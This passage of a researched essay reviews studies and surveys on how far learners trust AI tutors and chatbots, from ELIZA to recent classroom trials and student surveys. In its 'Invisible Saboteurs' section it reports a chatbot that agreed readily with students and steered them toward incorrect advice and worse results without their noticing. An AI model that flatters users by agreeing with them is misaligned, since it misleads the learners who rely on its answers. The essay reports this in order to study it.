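These experiments measured social effort, and people who make less effort may also confide more. *It's only a computer* (2014), a study of clinical interviews, argues that people should be less afraid to disclose things to a virtual interviewer and less concerned with the impression they make. A man who drinks too much might tell a program how much he really drinks but tell a nurse half that amount. If the argument is right, telling users that they are talking to a machine would lower one kind of trust, because they would stop taking it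 for a person, but raise another, because they would confide in it more. The behavior of Weizenbaum's secretary would then not be unusual.

The Turing tests give some indirect evidence about whether explaining how a program works, rather than just disclosing that it is one, would change how people treat it. In 2023, judges who said they knew about language models were more accurate, mainly because those who knew nothing did worse than everyone else. Accuracy also rose as people played more games. But in the later tests, in which Jones and Bergen assigned partners more carefully, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect, and the 15-minute test found no effect of either. The judges rated their own knowledge, and none were randomly chosen to be taught how the models work, so the results can't show what an explanation would do. They do make it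 unlikely that general familiarity with AI gives much protection.

Warnings can also make people too suspicious. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. This is sensible advice, but the judges in his 2023 test were already so suspicious that they took a third of the real people for machines. A student who has learned only that AI makes mistakes may similarly start to doubt its correct answers, so a useful warning would have to specify which answers to doubt.

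### A rebuilt ELIZA in Rotterdam

In *Social Interaction with Computers*, Pruijt (2006) describes a class at Erasmus University Rotterdam in which students learned how ELIZA worked by writing rules for it. The copies of ELIZA he found were much simpler than the program in Weizenbaum's paper, so he built a new one in Excel. He replaced the therapist with a research adviser who knows nothing about the student's topic but can always ask about method.

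In his sample conversation, the user wants to study street violence, and the program asks for a conceptual model of it. Later the user types "often there is alcohol involved", and the program replies GOOD. Someone who doesn't know the script could take this as approval of a promising idea, though the program had no way to evaluate it. This script therefore gave users more to rely on than DOCTOR did.

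Pruijt gave the class a very basic script, and small teams of students added keywords and rules. They had to decide where in the list each new rule belonged. Anyone who typed "tracing" could watch each operation the program performed. The teams' rules ranged from adequate to "cunningly designed", and one team wrote new code to make the program easier to use.

This explains much more than a line of small print saying that a chatbot can make mistakes. A student who has typed GOOD into a spreadsheet cell knows that the program will print it whether the idea is good or bad. But Pruijt was developing a teaching exercise and did not measure trust, in any of its five senses, before or after it. The students also worked on a program simple enough to read in full, which nobody can do with a language model.

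Pruijt called the published information about ELIZA's effect on its users anecdotal. He found the story of the vice president at the teletype hard to believe because it depends on so many coincidences. He knew the story from later retellings, one of which suggested it might be a myth. Bobrow's own account explains most of the coincidences.

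## Trials of present AI tutors: errors, reliance and learning

Researchers measure over-trust in AI tutors (teaching programs built on large language models) by planting false statements in the programs' answers and counting how many learners accept them, a method nobody tried with ELIZA.

### False answers in a statistics lesson

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) programmed an introductory statistics chatbot to make particular factual errors about whatever topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could check its answers in an online textbook or with search engines. They could also report a problem by clicking a button under each answer, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

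Learners had, on average, about a 15 percent chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Li's university, Stevens Institute of Technology. Participants who encountered errors solved 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems, while a group whose chatbot made none solved 60 to 66 percent of the same problems.

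It would be wrong to conclude that the other 85 percent of the errors all fooled someone. Take 100 occasions on which a learner meets an error, and use the middle of each range, 27.5 and 63 percent. Suppose that learners who reported an error then did as well as the group without errors, so that they solved about 9.5 of their 15 problems. The remaining correct answers must come from the 85 occasions without a report:

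(27.5 − 0.63 × 15) / 85 ≈ 0.21

When learners did not report the chatbot's error, their success rate fell from about 63 percent to 21 percent. They therefore failed about two out of every three problems they would otherwise have solved. They may have solved the rest because they noticed the error without reporting it, or ignored the chatbot. The estimate is rough, because people who report errors are probably already better at statistics.

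Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who know too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and Li thinks its fluent, confident wording encouraged this assumption. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. This may be because trust makes people careless, but if the researchers asked about trust after the lesson, catching an error may instead have lowered participants' trust.

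Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores most among women and people who knew little about the subject. Li suggests that teachers wait to use such chatbots until students have learned the basics, though the study did not test this.

The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups of learners may explain part of the gap in scores, but probably not all of it, since the gap was more than 30 percentage points.

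### Learners who noticed more

Errors do not always stop people from learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve math problems. One group got accurate feedback, one got feedback that was wrong half the time, one got feedback that was always wrong, and one got none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result.

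Learners can fairly easily catch a tutor that is always wrong, but when it is wrong half the time, they have to sort good feedback from bad. The group whose tutor was wrong half the time showed no statistically significant improvement, though this may be due to chance, since each group had only about 63 people. The final test repeated the questions from the first one, so it could not show whether learners could solve new problems.

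*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) tested 38 engineering students, who were much harder to fool. Each student saw two correct and two incorrect physics solutions by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The students rejected 70 of the 76 incorrect solutions they saw (92 percent), but they also rejected 16 of the 76 correct ones, so they made more mistakes through suspicion than through trust. The rejections of correct solutions matter as much as the detection rate, because a student who distrusted everything would have caught every error.

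The engineering students caught 92 percent of the errors, while Li's participants reported 15 percent. Prior knowledge could help explain the gap, since the engineering students had taken the relevant courses or were taking them, and many of Li's participants were new to the topic. Steinbach's experiment gives this explanation some support, because learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback. The task may also have mattered. The engineering students only had to judge the solutions, whereas Li's participants had problems to solve and could report errors along the way.

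It is less clear that experience with AI protects users. Li's less experienced chatbot users reported fewer errors, but in Deutsch and Oca's sample, students who used AI more frequently tended to judge the solutions less accurately (a moderate correlation of −0.36). Students who are weak at physics may use AI more because they need the help, which would produce the same correlation even if AI made no one careless.

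### How often the tutor is wrong

Accepting an answer without checking it is over-trust only if the tutor is wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile. Current error rates vary greatly by task. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK schools, human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages that Google's teaching model LearnLM had drafted for math students. Only 0.1 percent contained factual errors. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of questions from standard physics tests, and it answered 76 percent correctly in mechanics and 57 percent in electricity and magnetism. On two mechanics questions it chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts, so a student who asked again to make sure would have got the same wrong answer.

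If checking an answer takes a minute, a student would need about 17 hours to find one error at LearnLM's error rate, so copying its answers without checking is reasonable. At GPT-5.1's error rate in electricity and magnetism, finding an error would take two or three minutes, and copying without checking would be reckless.

The two rates measure slightly different things, however, because the physics tests counted answers and the UK trial counted messages. A message such as "What could you try first?" can hardly be false, and DOCTOR's questions were safe from error for the same reason. A tutor that mostly asks questions will therefore have a low error rate per message even if it is less reliable when it states a fact. The UK trial also provides little evidence about trust in machines, because the platform presented the tutor to students as human, as Oreopoulos and Low (2026) note in *One Click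 Away*.

The error rate also matters in judging how students behave outside the laboratory. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzes 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for a quiz. Students followed incorrect advice and got the answer wrong in only 13 of them, and the paper concludes that they did not over-rely on AI. But that number may be low because ChatGPT gave little incorrect advice. Students rejected incorrect advice and answered correctly in nine conversations, fewer than the 13 in which they followed it and answered wrongly.

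In another 46 conversations, students followed advice that was true but irrelevant, and got the answer wrong. That brings the cases of misplaced reliance to 59, compared with 46 in which students ignored correct advice and failed. In the largest group, 66 conversations, students followed correct advice and still failed. Those students trusted ChatGPT appropriately but needed a better explanation, or more practice in using one.

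A chatbot that readily agrees with students can worsen their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students debugged machine-learning models with two chatbots, one of which agreed with the user more readily. The students relied on both about equally, but they followed more of the agreeable chatbot's incorrect or irrelevant advice and got worse results with it. They did not seem to notice the effect, and measuring only how much they relied on each chatbot would not have revealed it. The sample was small, but each student used both chatbots, so differences between people can't easily explain the result.

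### Warnings and stated doubt

One obvious remedy is to have the tutor express uncertainty. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one chatbot that always did this and another that gave shorter answers. Learners adopted fewer incorrect answers from the first chatbot, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers think the expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using a chatbot need another reason to stay engaged.

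If a tutor marks every answer as uncertain, a learner can't tell which ones to check. If one answer in ten is wrong and the tutor marks only three as uncertain, including the wrong one, she would have to check three answers instead of ten.

Shorter answers helped learners detect errors of logic, perhaps because a faulty step is easier to see in less text. But learners did not consult other sources any more often, so they would probably still have missed false statements that were logically consistent.

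In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who practiced algebra with a cartoon fox called Maddox. At the start of the lesson, some pupils read a warning that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages. Maddox used fixed rules rather than a language model and made no mistakes in either version.

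Pupils who read the warning asked Maddox for more hints than the other group did, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. The groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned pupils may have questioned the hints and wanted clarification, or become less sure of themselves. Either is possible, though one might expect pupils to consult a source less after being told it is unreliable. Asking the same source again is also a poor way to check it, since it may repeat its mistake, as GPT-5.1 did when it gave the same wrong answer a hundred times. Canceled classes kept many pupils from taking the final test, so the experiment can't show whether the extra hints helped anyone learn.

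### The Turkish experiment

A tutor can also do harm by giving correct answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During math practice, some students used GPT Base, OpenAI's GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. Others used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints rather than answers. A third group had only their usual materials. All of them later took an exam without help.

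| Version | Practice, compared with no chatbot | Exam, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | about the same |

A practice score earned with a chatbot reflects both the student's ability and the chatbot's. Suppose a student can solve four problems out of ten alone. With GPT Base she hands in about six correct answers, and her teacher may think she is making progress. But the chatbot supplied at least two of them, and she may not have seriously attempted the other four. Trying a method, getting stuck and finding the mistake prepare her for the exam, and copying lets her skip those steps. If students without a chatbot average 50 points on the exam, a 17 percent reduction means her group averages about 41.

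The earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch". Such reliance is not necessarily over-trust. GPT Base answered only about half of the practice problems correctly, so students who copied its answers without checking did rely on it more than its accuracy justified. But they would have missed the same practice even if every answer had been right. A tutor that made no errors could therefore still leave students worse at math, and skill at detecting errors would not protect them.

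Students with GPT Tutor, the version that gave hints, had a 127 percent advantage in practice but did about as well on the exam as they would have without a chatbot. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm without adding much learning. GPT Tutor also had solutions and advice on common mistakes from teachers, which GPT Base lacked, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between the two versions came from withholding answers and how much from giving better help.

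### Limits that help and limits that don't

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also found that results depended on how students used AI, but their overall result was better. They had supervised undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students with AI scored higher on a test they took alone immediately afterward, and somewhat higher a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. AI also let students spend more of their time reading and searching for information and less writing. That probably helped them on a test of the topic, whereas the Turkish students gave up practicing what their exam measured.

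Stricter limits are not always better. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke randomly assigned 334 university students to three groups as they prepared for an exam that rewarded good results. One group had only a textbook, one could use an AI tutor after first reading on their own, and one could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

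That rule resembles Li's advice to learn the basics before using a chatbot, but here it made results worse. The results may differ from those in Turkey because there was less to copy. A student doing exercises can ask for the answers, while a student reading a textbook chapter is more likely to ask what a paragraph means. If she has to wait to ask, she just reads the paragraph without understanding it.

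### Sierra Leone: a tutor inside the lesson

Two large randomized trials reported in 2026 gave students AI tutors as part of their ordinary schooling. The more encouraging trial, described in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), enrolled 1,763 students in 48 math classrooms in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's chatbot Gemini. In about half of their lessons over eight weeks, the teachers in these classrooms introduced a topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini, and then led a class discussion.

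Math scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Google DeepMind (2026) equated the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning. That figure is large because the conversion assumes that students in low- and middle-income countries gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year.

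The students who started out strongest benefited most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation that a student's starting level was above the average. A student who started one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below it would gain only about 0.06.

Google was testing its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the tests, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. The data are also incomplete for some students. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, presumably those who took both tests.

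The larger problem is that the trial cannot show how much Gemini itself contributed. Students in the Gemini classrooms also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson plan, and no group used the devices and lesson plan without AI. All the teachers had the same training, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this limitation and call the teachers' part just as essential.

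The conversation records are better evidence of reliance than the scores are. Students mainly sought direct answers in only 5 percent of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in 2.1 percent of its messages. This looks very different from how students used GPT Base in Turkey. But in the Gemini trial, a teacher had set the task, students shared the screen with a classmate, and the program usually answered with a question. The students may have been less tempted to copy, or they may just have had less opportunity. Their roughly 15 hours with Gemini are not evidence of trust either, because their teachers had scheduled the sessions.

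### Grades and trust

A lower grade after using an AI tutor doesn't always mean that the student trusted it too much. A student who believes a false explanation and repeats it in the exam has done so. But grades can also fall when a student gets correct answers from the tutor and never practices, or when he trusts it too little and spends an hour checking everything it tells him, leaving no time for the reading.

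Better grades also don't show whether students trusted the tutor. The students in Sierra Leone may have learned more because they believed Gemini, or because they argued with it in pairs. To find out, the researchers would have had to plant errors, as Li did, or record which answers students checked.

### Tennessee: one click away

The other large trial provides the best record of how often students use a tutor voluntarily. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years. They randomly chose grades within each school to practice math on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, during daily sessions for students below grade level. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available beside every problem and withheld answers and asked guiding questions, much as GPT Tutor did. Students in the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included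 math software without a conversational tutor.

Math scores rose by roughly 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low also estimate a gain of 0.14 for students who took part throughout the second year. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasizes this larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a fair estimate of what the whole program does for students who stay in it, but it doesn't isolate the tutor's effect. The gains were about as large as earlier research would predict from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI.

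The tutor probably contributed little because students seldom used it. Nearly all (96 percent) sent Khanmigo at least one message, but after that the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were clicks on a suggested prompt or answers of a word or two to Khanmigo's questions. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Taylor's relativity students had also tended to let the program lead, but they kept talking to it.

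Younger children behaved similarly. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Although the schools set aside time for it, nearly half of the children who worked without a human helper never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Human tutors who encouraged the children raised weekly use by one to four minutes.

Most of the students in Tennessee were curious enough to try the program but then made little use of it, even when they had just got something wrong. It was far more capable than ELIZA, free, approved by their school and one click away. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't resist a machine that converses.

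Students can trust a tutor and still rarely use it. Many avoid asking anyone for help, even teachers they trust. Others may not know what to ask, and Khan Academy's leaders have said that students often struggled to put their questions into words. Khanmigo also would not give students the answer, which is what the Turkish students seem to have wanted most from GPT Base. The Tennessee students might have clicked far more often on a tutor that solved the problem for them. Withholding answers protects students from copying, but it may also give them less reason to open the tutor.

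Khan Academy has responded by making Khanmigo start automatically. In January 2026 it began opening the tutor soon after a page loaded, and later that year it redesigned the program so that Khanmigo becomes active during practice without a click. A smaller experiment in the same district provides some evidence of what more use would achieve. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Help from the tutor made students more accurate on the next question, but on a short test a week later the estimated benefit was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

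## What surveys and usage records say about students' trust in AI

Few students do their schoolwork with a tutor like the one in the Tennessee trial. For Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), the research organization NORC interviewed 1,017 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. Among those who used AI for schoolwork, 68 percent used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and 14 percent used tutoring programs such as Khanmigo. Nobody plants errors in these everyday conversations, so the evidence about trust comes from students' survey answers and from what they type.

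### How often students say they check

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) includes the most direct question about whether students check what AI tells them. The polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Great Britain in April 2026 and asked the 899 who used AI how often they "check or verify the output" in their work or studies. Fifteen percent said always, 28 percent usually, 37 percent sometimes, 15 percent rarely and 4 percent never. Workers who used AI gave similar answers, so students do not seem unusually careless.

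The true figures are probably lower, because students know they ought to check. Students also mean different things by "checking". One looks up every reference in the library catalog, while another rereads the text and decides that it sounds right.

Of the same 899 students, 37 percent had used AI output that contained factual errors, and 31 percent had used output with invented sources, quotes or statistics. When Opinium asked how much trouble such problems had caused, 55 percent said a minor inconvenience or none, and 9 percent said a serious problem. If errors cause this little trouble, students have some reason to check only the answers that matter. But students could report only the errors they had noticed, and those who rarely check probably miss more.

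### Copying answers and asking AI to mark them

Common Sense Media asked teenagers, "In what ways do you use an AI tool for schoolwork?" and let them choose several answers. A quarter of the AI users said they get an answer and use it as it is, and 31 percent said they rewrite it "to sound like me". Both are forms of reliance, since rewording an answer leaves any mistakes in place. The question did not cover frequency, so a teenager who copied one answer counts the same as one who copies every night.

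More of them, 43 percent, use AI to check whether their finished answers are correct, which was also the job of Taylor's relativity tutor. A student who crosses out a correct answer because a chatbot marks it wrong has trusted the chatbot over her own reasoning. The survey did not cover what teenagers do when their answer differs from the chatbot's.

For *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed about 800 American teachers and 1,000 students about the 2024–25 school year on behalf of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. Of the teachers, 71 percent worried that students who regularly converse with AI would believe what it told them, or not question its accuracy. This figure doesn't measure how many students did so. In Common Sense Media's survey, only 26 percent of teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed how to tell whether information from AI is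 accurate.

### Fear of errors and fear of dependence

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. Its sponsor, Kortext, has its own AI study tool. When students were asked for "reasons which make you less likely to use AI tools for your studies", 35 percent chose false results, down from 51 percent a year earlier.

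This drop could mean that students had grown more trusting, that the chatbots had improved, or that students had learned which tasks were safe to give them. The share put off by AI's environmental impact rose from 15 to 23 percent, so students had not simply ticked fewer boxes. The question also measures what discourages students, not what they believe. Only 5 percent said that nothing put them off, yet 95 percent had used AI in some way that academic year.

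American students, too, worry about AI but use it. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,214 people aged 12 to 29 by RAND, a research organization. According to MeriTalk SLG's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules*, 62 percent of students used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48 percent in May. Over the same year, the share who said that using AI more for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose to 67 percent. Schwartz told Education Week (2026) that students' belief "isn't proof" of harm, but that a handful of studies pointed the same way.

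Fear of depending on AI is different from distrust of its answers. A student who worries that AI will do her thinking for her presumably expects it to think fairly well. The worry is also a poor predictor of who uses AI. In the RAND survey, 75 percent of female students and 59 percent of male students said AI harmed critical thinking, but the two groups were equally likely to use it, according to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*. Still, 55 percent of students in the King's College London survey had deliberately done a task without AI to keep up the skill.

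### Students who hold back

Many students use AI very little. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in September and October 2025. Forty-five percent had never used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and only 10 percent did all or most of their schoolwork with one. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers what they usually do first when they are stuck, 26 percent said they ask a teacher or parent, 25 percent try to work it out alone, and 10 percent use an AI tool. Another 12 percent start with a web search, which may show an AI summary.

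Some students don't use AI even when it is part of the class, much as Khanmigo had little use in Tennessee. *Do Students Rely on AI?* describes a field study from autumn 2023 in which ChatGPT replaced human study partners for half an hour of each session. Of the 216 students assigned to ChatGPT, 34 did not use it on any quiz problem.

These students may not distrust AI's answers. The British undergraduates' most common reason for using AI less was the risk that their university would accuse them of cheating (42 percent), ahead of false results. In Common Sense Media's survey, 23 percent of teenagers said their school bans AI. Teenagers also think fairly well of AI as a teacher. McClain and colleagues asked them whether AI would do various tasks better or worse than people. Teaching a skill was the only task where more teenagers chose better (about a third) than worse (about a quarter). In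 the survey by Laird and colleagues, 38 percent of students said they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something. That is far more than the 10 percent who turn to AI first when stuck, although the two surveys questioned different students a year apart.

Too much caution can also harm students, but none of these surveys included a question about how often students had rejected an answer that turned out to be right, so they can't show whether students trust AI too little.

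### What students type

The largest analysis of real conversations comes from Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude and so has an interest in how students' use of it looks. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* reports that the company filtered a million conversations from users with university email addresses down to 574,740 academic ones from an 18-day period. This method excluded students who had signed up with a private address. Computer science students made up 38.6 percent of the users but only 5.4 percent of American students, so the sample does not represent students in general.

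Anthropic sorted the conversations by what the student wanted (a solved problem or a piece of work, such as an essay) and by whether the student asked for it directly or worked toward it with Claude. Each of the four combinations accounted for 23 to 29 percent of conversations, so students made direct requests in roughly half. These were not necessarily all requests for finished homework. Peters (2025), in *Empowering Educators*, describes direct problem solving as seeking straightforward answers to academic questions, which would presumably include asking what a word means. The company also published some unflattering examples, including students who wanted answers to multiple-choice questions or help getting copied text past plagiarism checks.

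*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) analyzes 142,526 queries that 309 students in a cybersecurity course sent to the course's AI tutor over a semester. The researchers classified only 3.5 percent of the queries as requests for a solution, 7.8 percent as attempts to understand a concept or a challenge, and 23.4 percent, the largest share, as requests for help with debugging.

The 3.5 percent looks small partly because it is a share of queries rather than conversations. It amounts to 4,984 requests, or about 16 per student. If each request came in a different conversation, about 20 percent of the 25,261 conversations would contain one. That share is fairer to compare with Anthropic's half, but it is still much lower. Part of the gap may be because Anthropic's category was broader and because the cybersecurity students may have taken such requests to other chatbots.

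A much smaller log, from an introductory programming course, shows a stronger interest in explanations. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) reports that students asked the tutor to explain a concept 61 times and asked how to solve a specific problem 38 times.

### Doubting AI without checking it

A student can distrust AI in general and still accept each answer it gives. If she thinks a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, she thinks any particular answer is 90 percent likely to be right. That may be good enough if nothing in the answer looks odd. Checking can take as long as solving the problem, and 45 percent of the British undergraduates said that saving time made them more likely to use AI.

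Many pupils in an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,000 13- to 18-year-olds found AI content hard to verify, according to Digital Watch's *Teenagers turn to AI for learning but struggle to spot false information*. Others see no need to check. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Of the four groups, students who had AI support but no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident, while those who had both AI and human feedback scored highest.

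Chat records can't establish how much students believe the answers they get. If a student asks for the derivative of a function, gets an answer and closes the window, the record doesn't show whether she copied it, compared it with her textbook or gave up on the problem. More than half of the conversations in the cybersecurity course had three queries or fewer. Longer conversations are ambiguous too. In about 11 percent of the queries, students asked the tutor to confirm something, and a student who types "so the port number is wrong?" may be trusting the tutor to check her idea or doubting its earlier answer.

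Researchers can learn more by looking at what a student does after a particular reply, but *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) notes that earlier studies generally did not link the two systematically. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* looks for signs of skillful AI use in conversations, so it would miss a student checking an answer in a library book. Anthropic's student analysis also removed personal content and reported only overall patterns, as Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching* explains. This protects students' privacy but prevents outsiders from comparing a conversation with the homework the student handed in.

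### Confiding in chatbots

Surveys show that a minority of students use AI for personal matters, as some people used DOCTOR. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Highly Distressed Students Use AI for Mental Health* reports figures for 675 students at two American institutions.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers, autumn 2025 | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
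| Stephenson and Armstrong | UK undergraduates, December 2025 | Using AI for friendship, company, advice or loneliness | 15% |
| Mass General Brigham | US college students, 2024–25 | Using AI for mental health | 18% |
| Laird and colleagues | US school students, 2024–25 | They "or a friend" getting mental health support from AI | 42% |

The last figure is probably so much higher because it includes friends. If 12 percent of students do this, and each respondent answers for herself and three friends, there is about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.88⁴) that at least one of the four has done it. The two American school surveys may therefore describe much the same behavior.

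Students with moderate or severe depression or severe anxiety were about twice as likely as others to use AI for mental health. This may be because they trust it more or just because they need more help.

In a survey by Linewize, a digital safety company, 60 percent of 353 American school employees said students confide in AI instead of talking to teachers, counselors or parents, according to EMARKETER's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students*. Linewize benefits if schools worry about this, and its figure shows how many employees believe it happens, not how many students do it.

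None of these surveys asked whether students confide in the program they study with. Laird and colleagues came closest, finding that 31 percent of students who had personal conversations with AI did so on a device, tool or software from their school, but that could mean an ordinary chatbot on a school laptop. In the cybersecurity log, only 1 percent of queries were "social turns", which probably include greetings and thanks. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him out of the room while she talked to ELIZA, and students may likewise hold back with a program whose records their instructors might read.

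Students are less reserved with a program meant for personal problems. EdSurge's *Students' AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (2025) reports on Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot that schools provide. In its report, the company rated 2 percent of conversations as high risk, and about 38 percent of the students in those conversations admitted to suicidal thoughts. In many cases the school had not known the students were struggling.

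Students may confide in a study assistant mostly about the subject they are studying. One British undergraduate valued being able to ask AI about confusing topics "without judgement" and as many times as necessary, much as Schwarz and colleagues had expected in 1969. The cybersecurity students told their tutor 4,458 times that they were confused, more than three times as often as they sent it social remarks.
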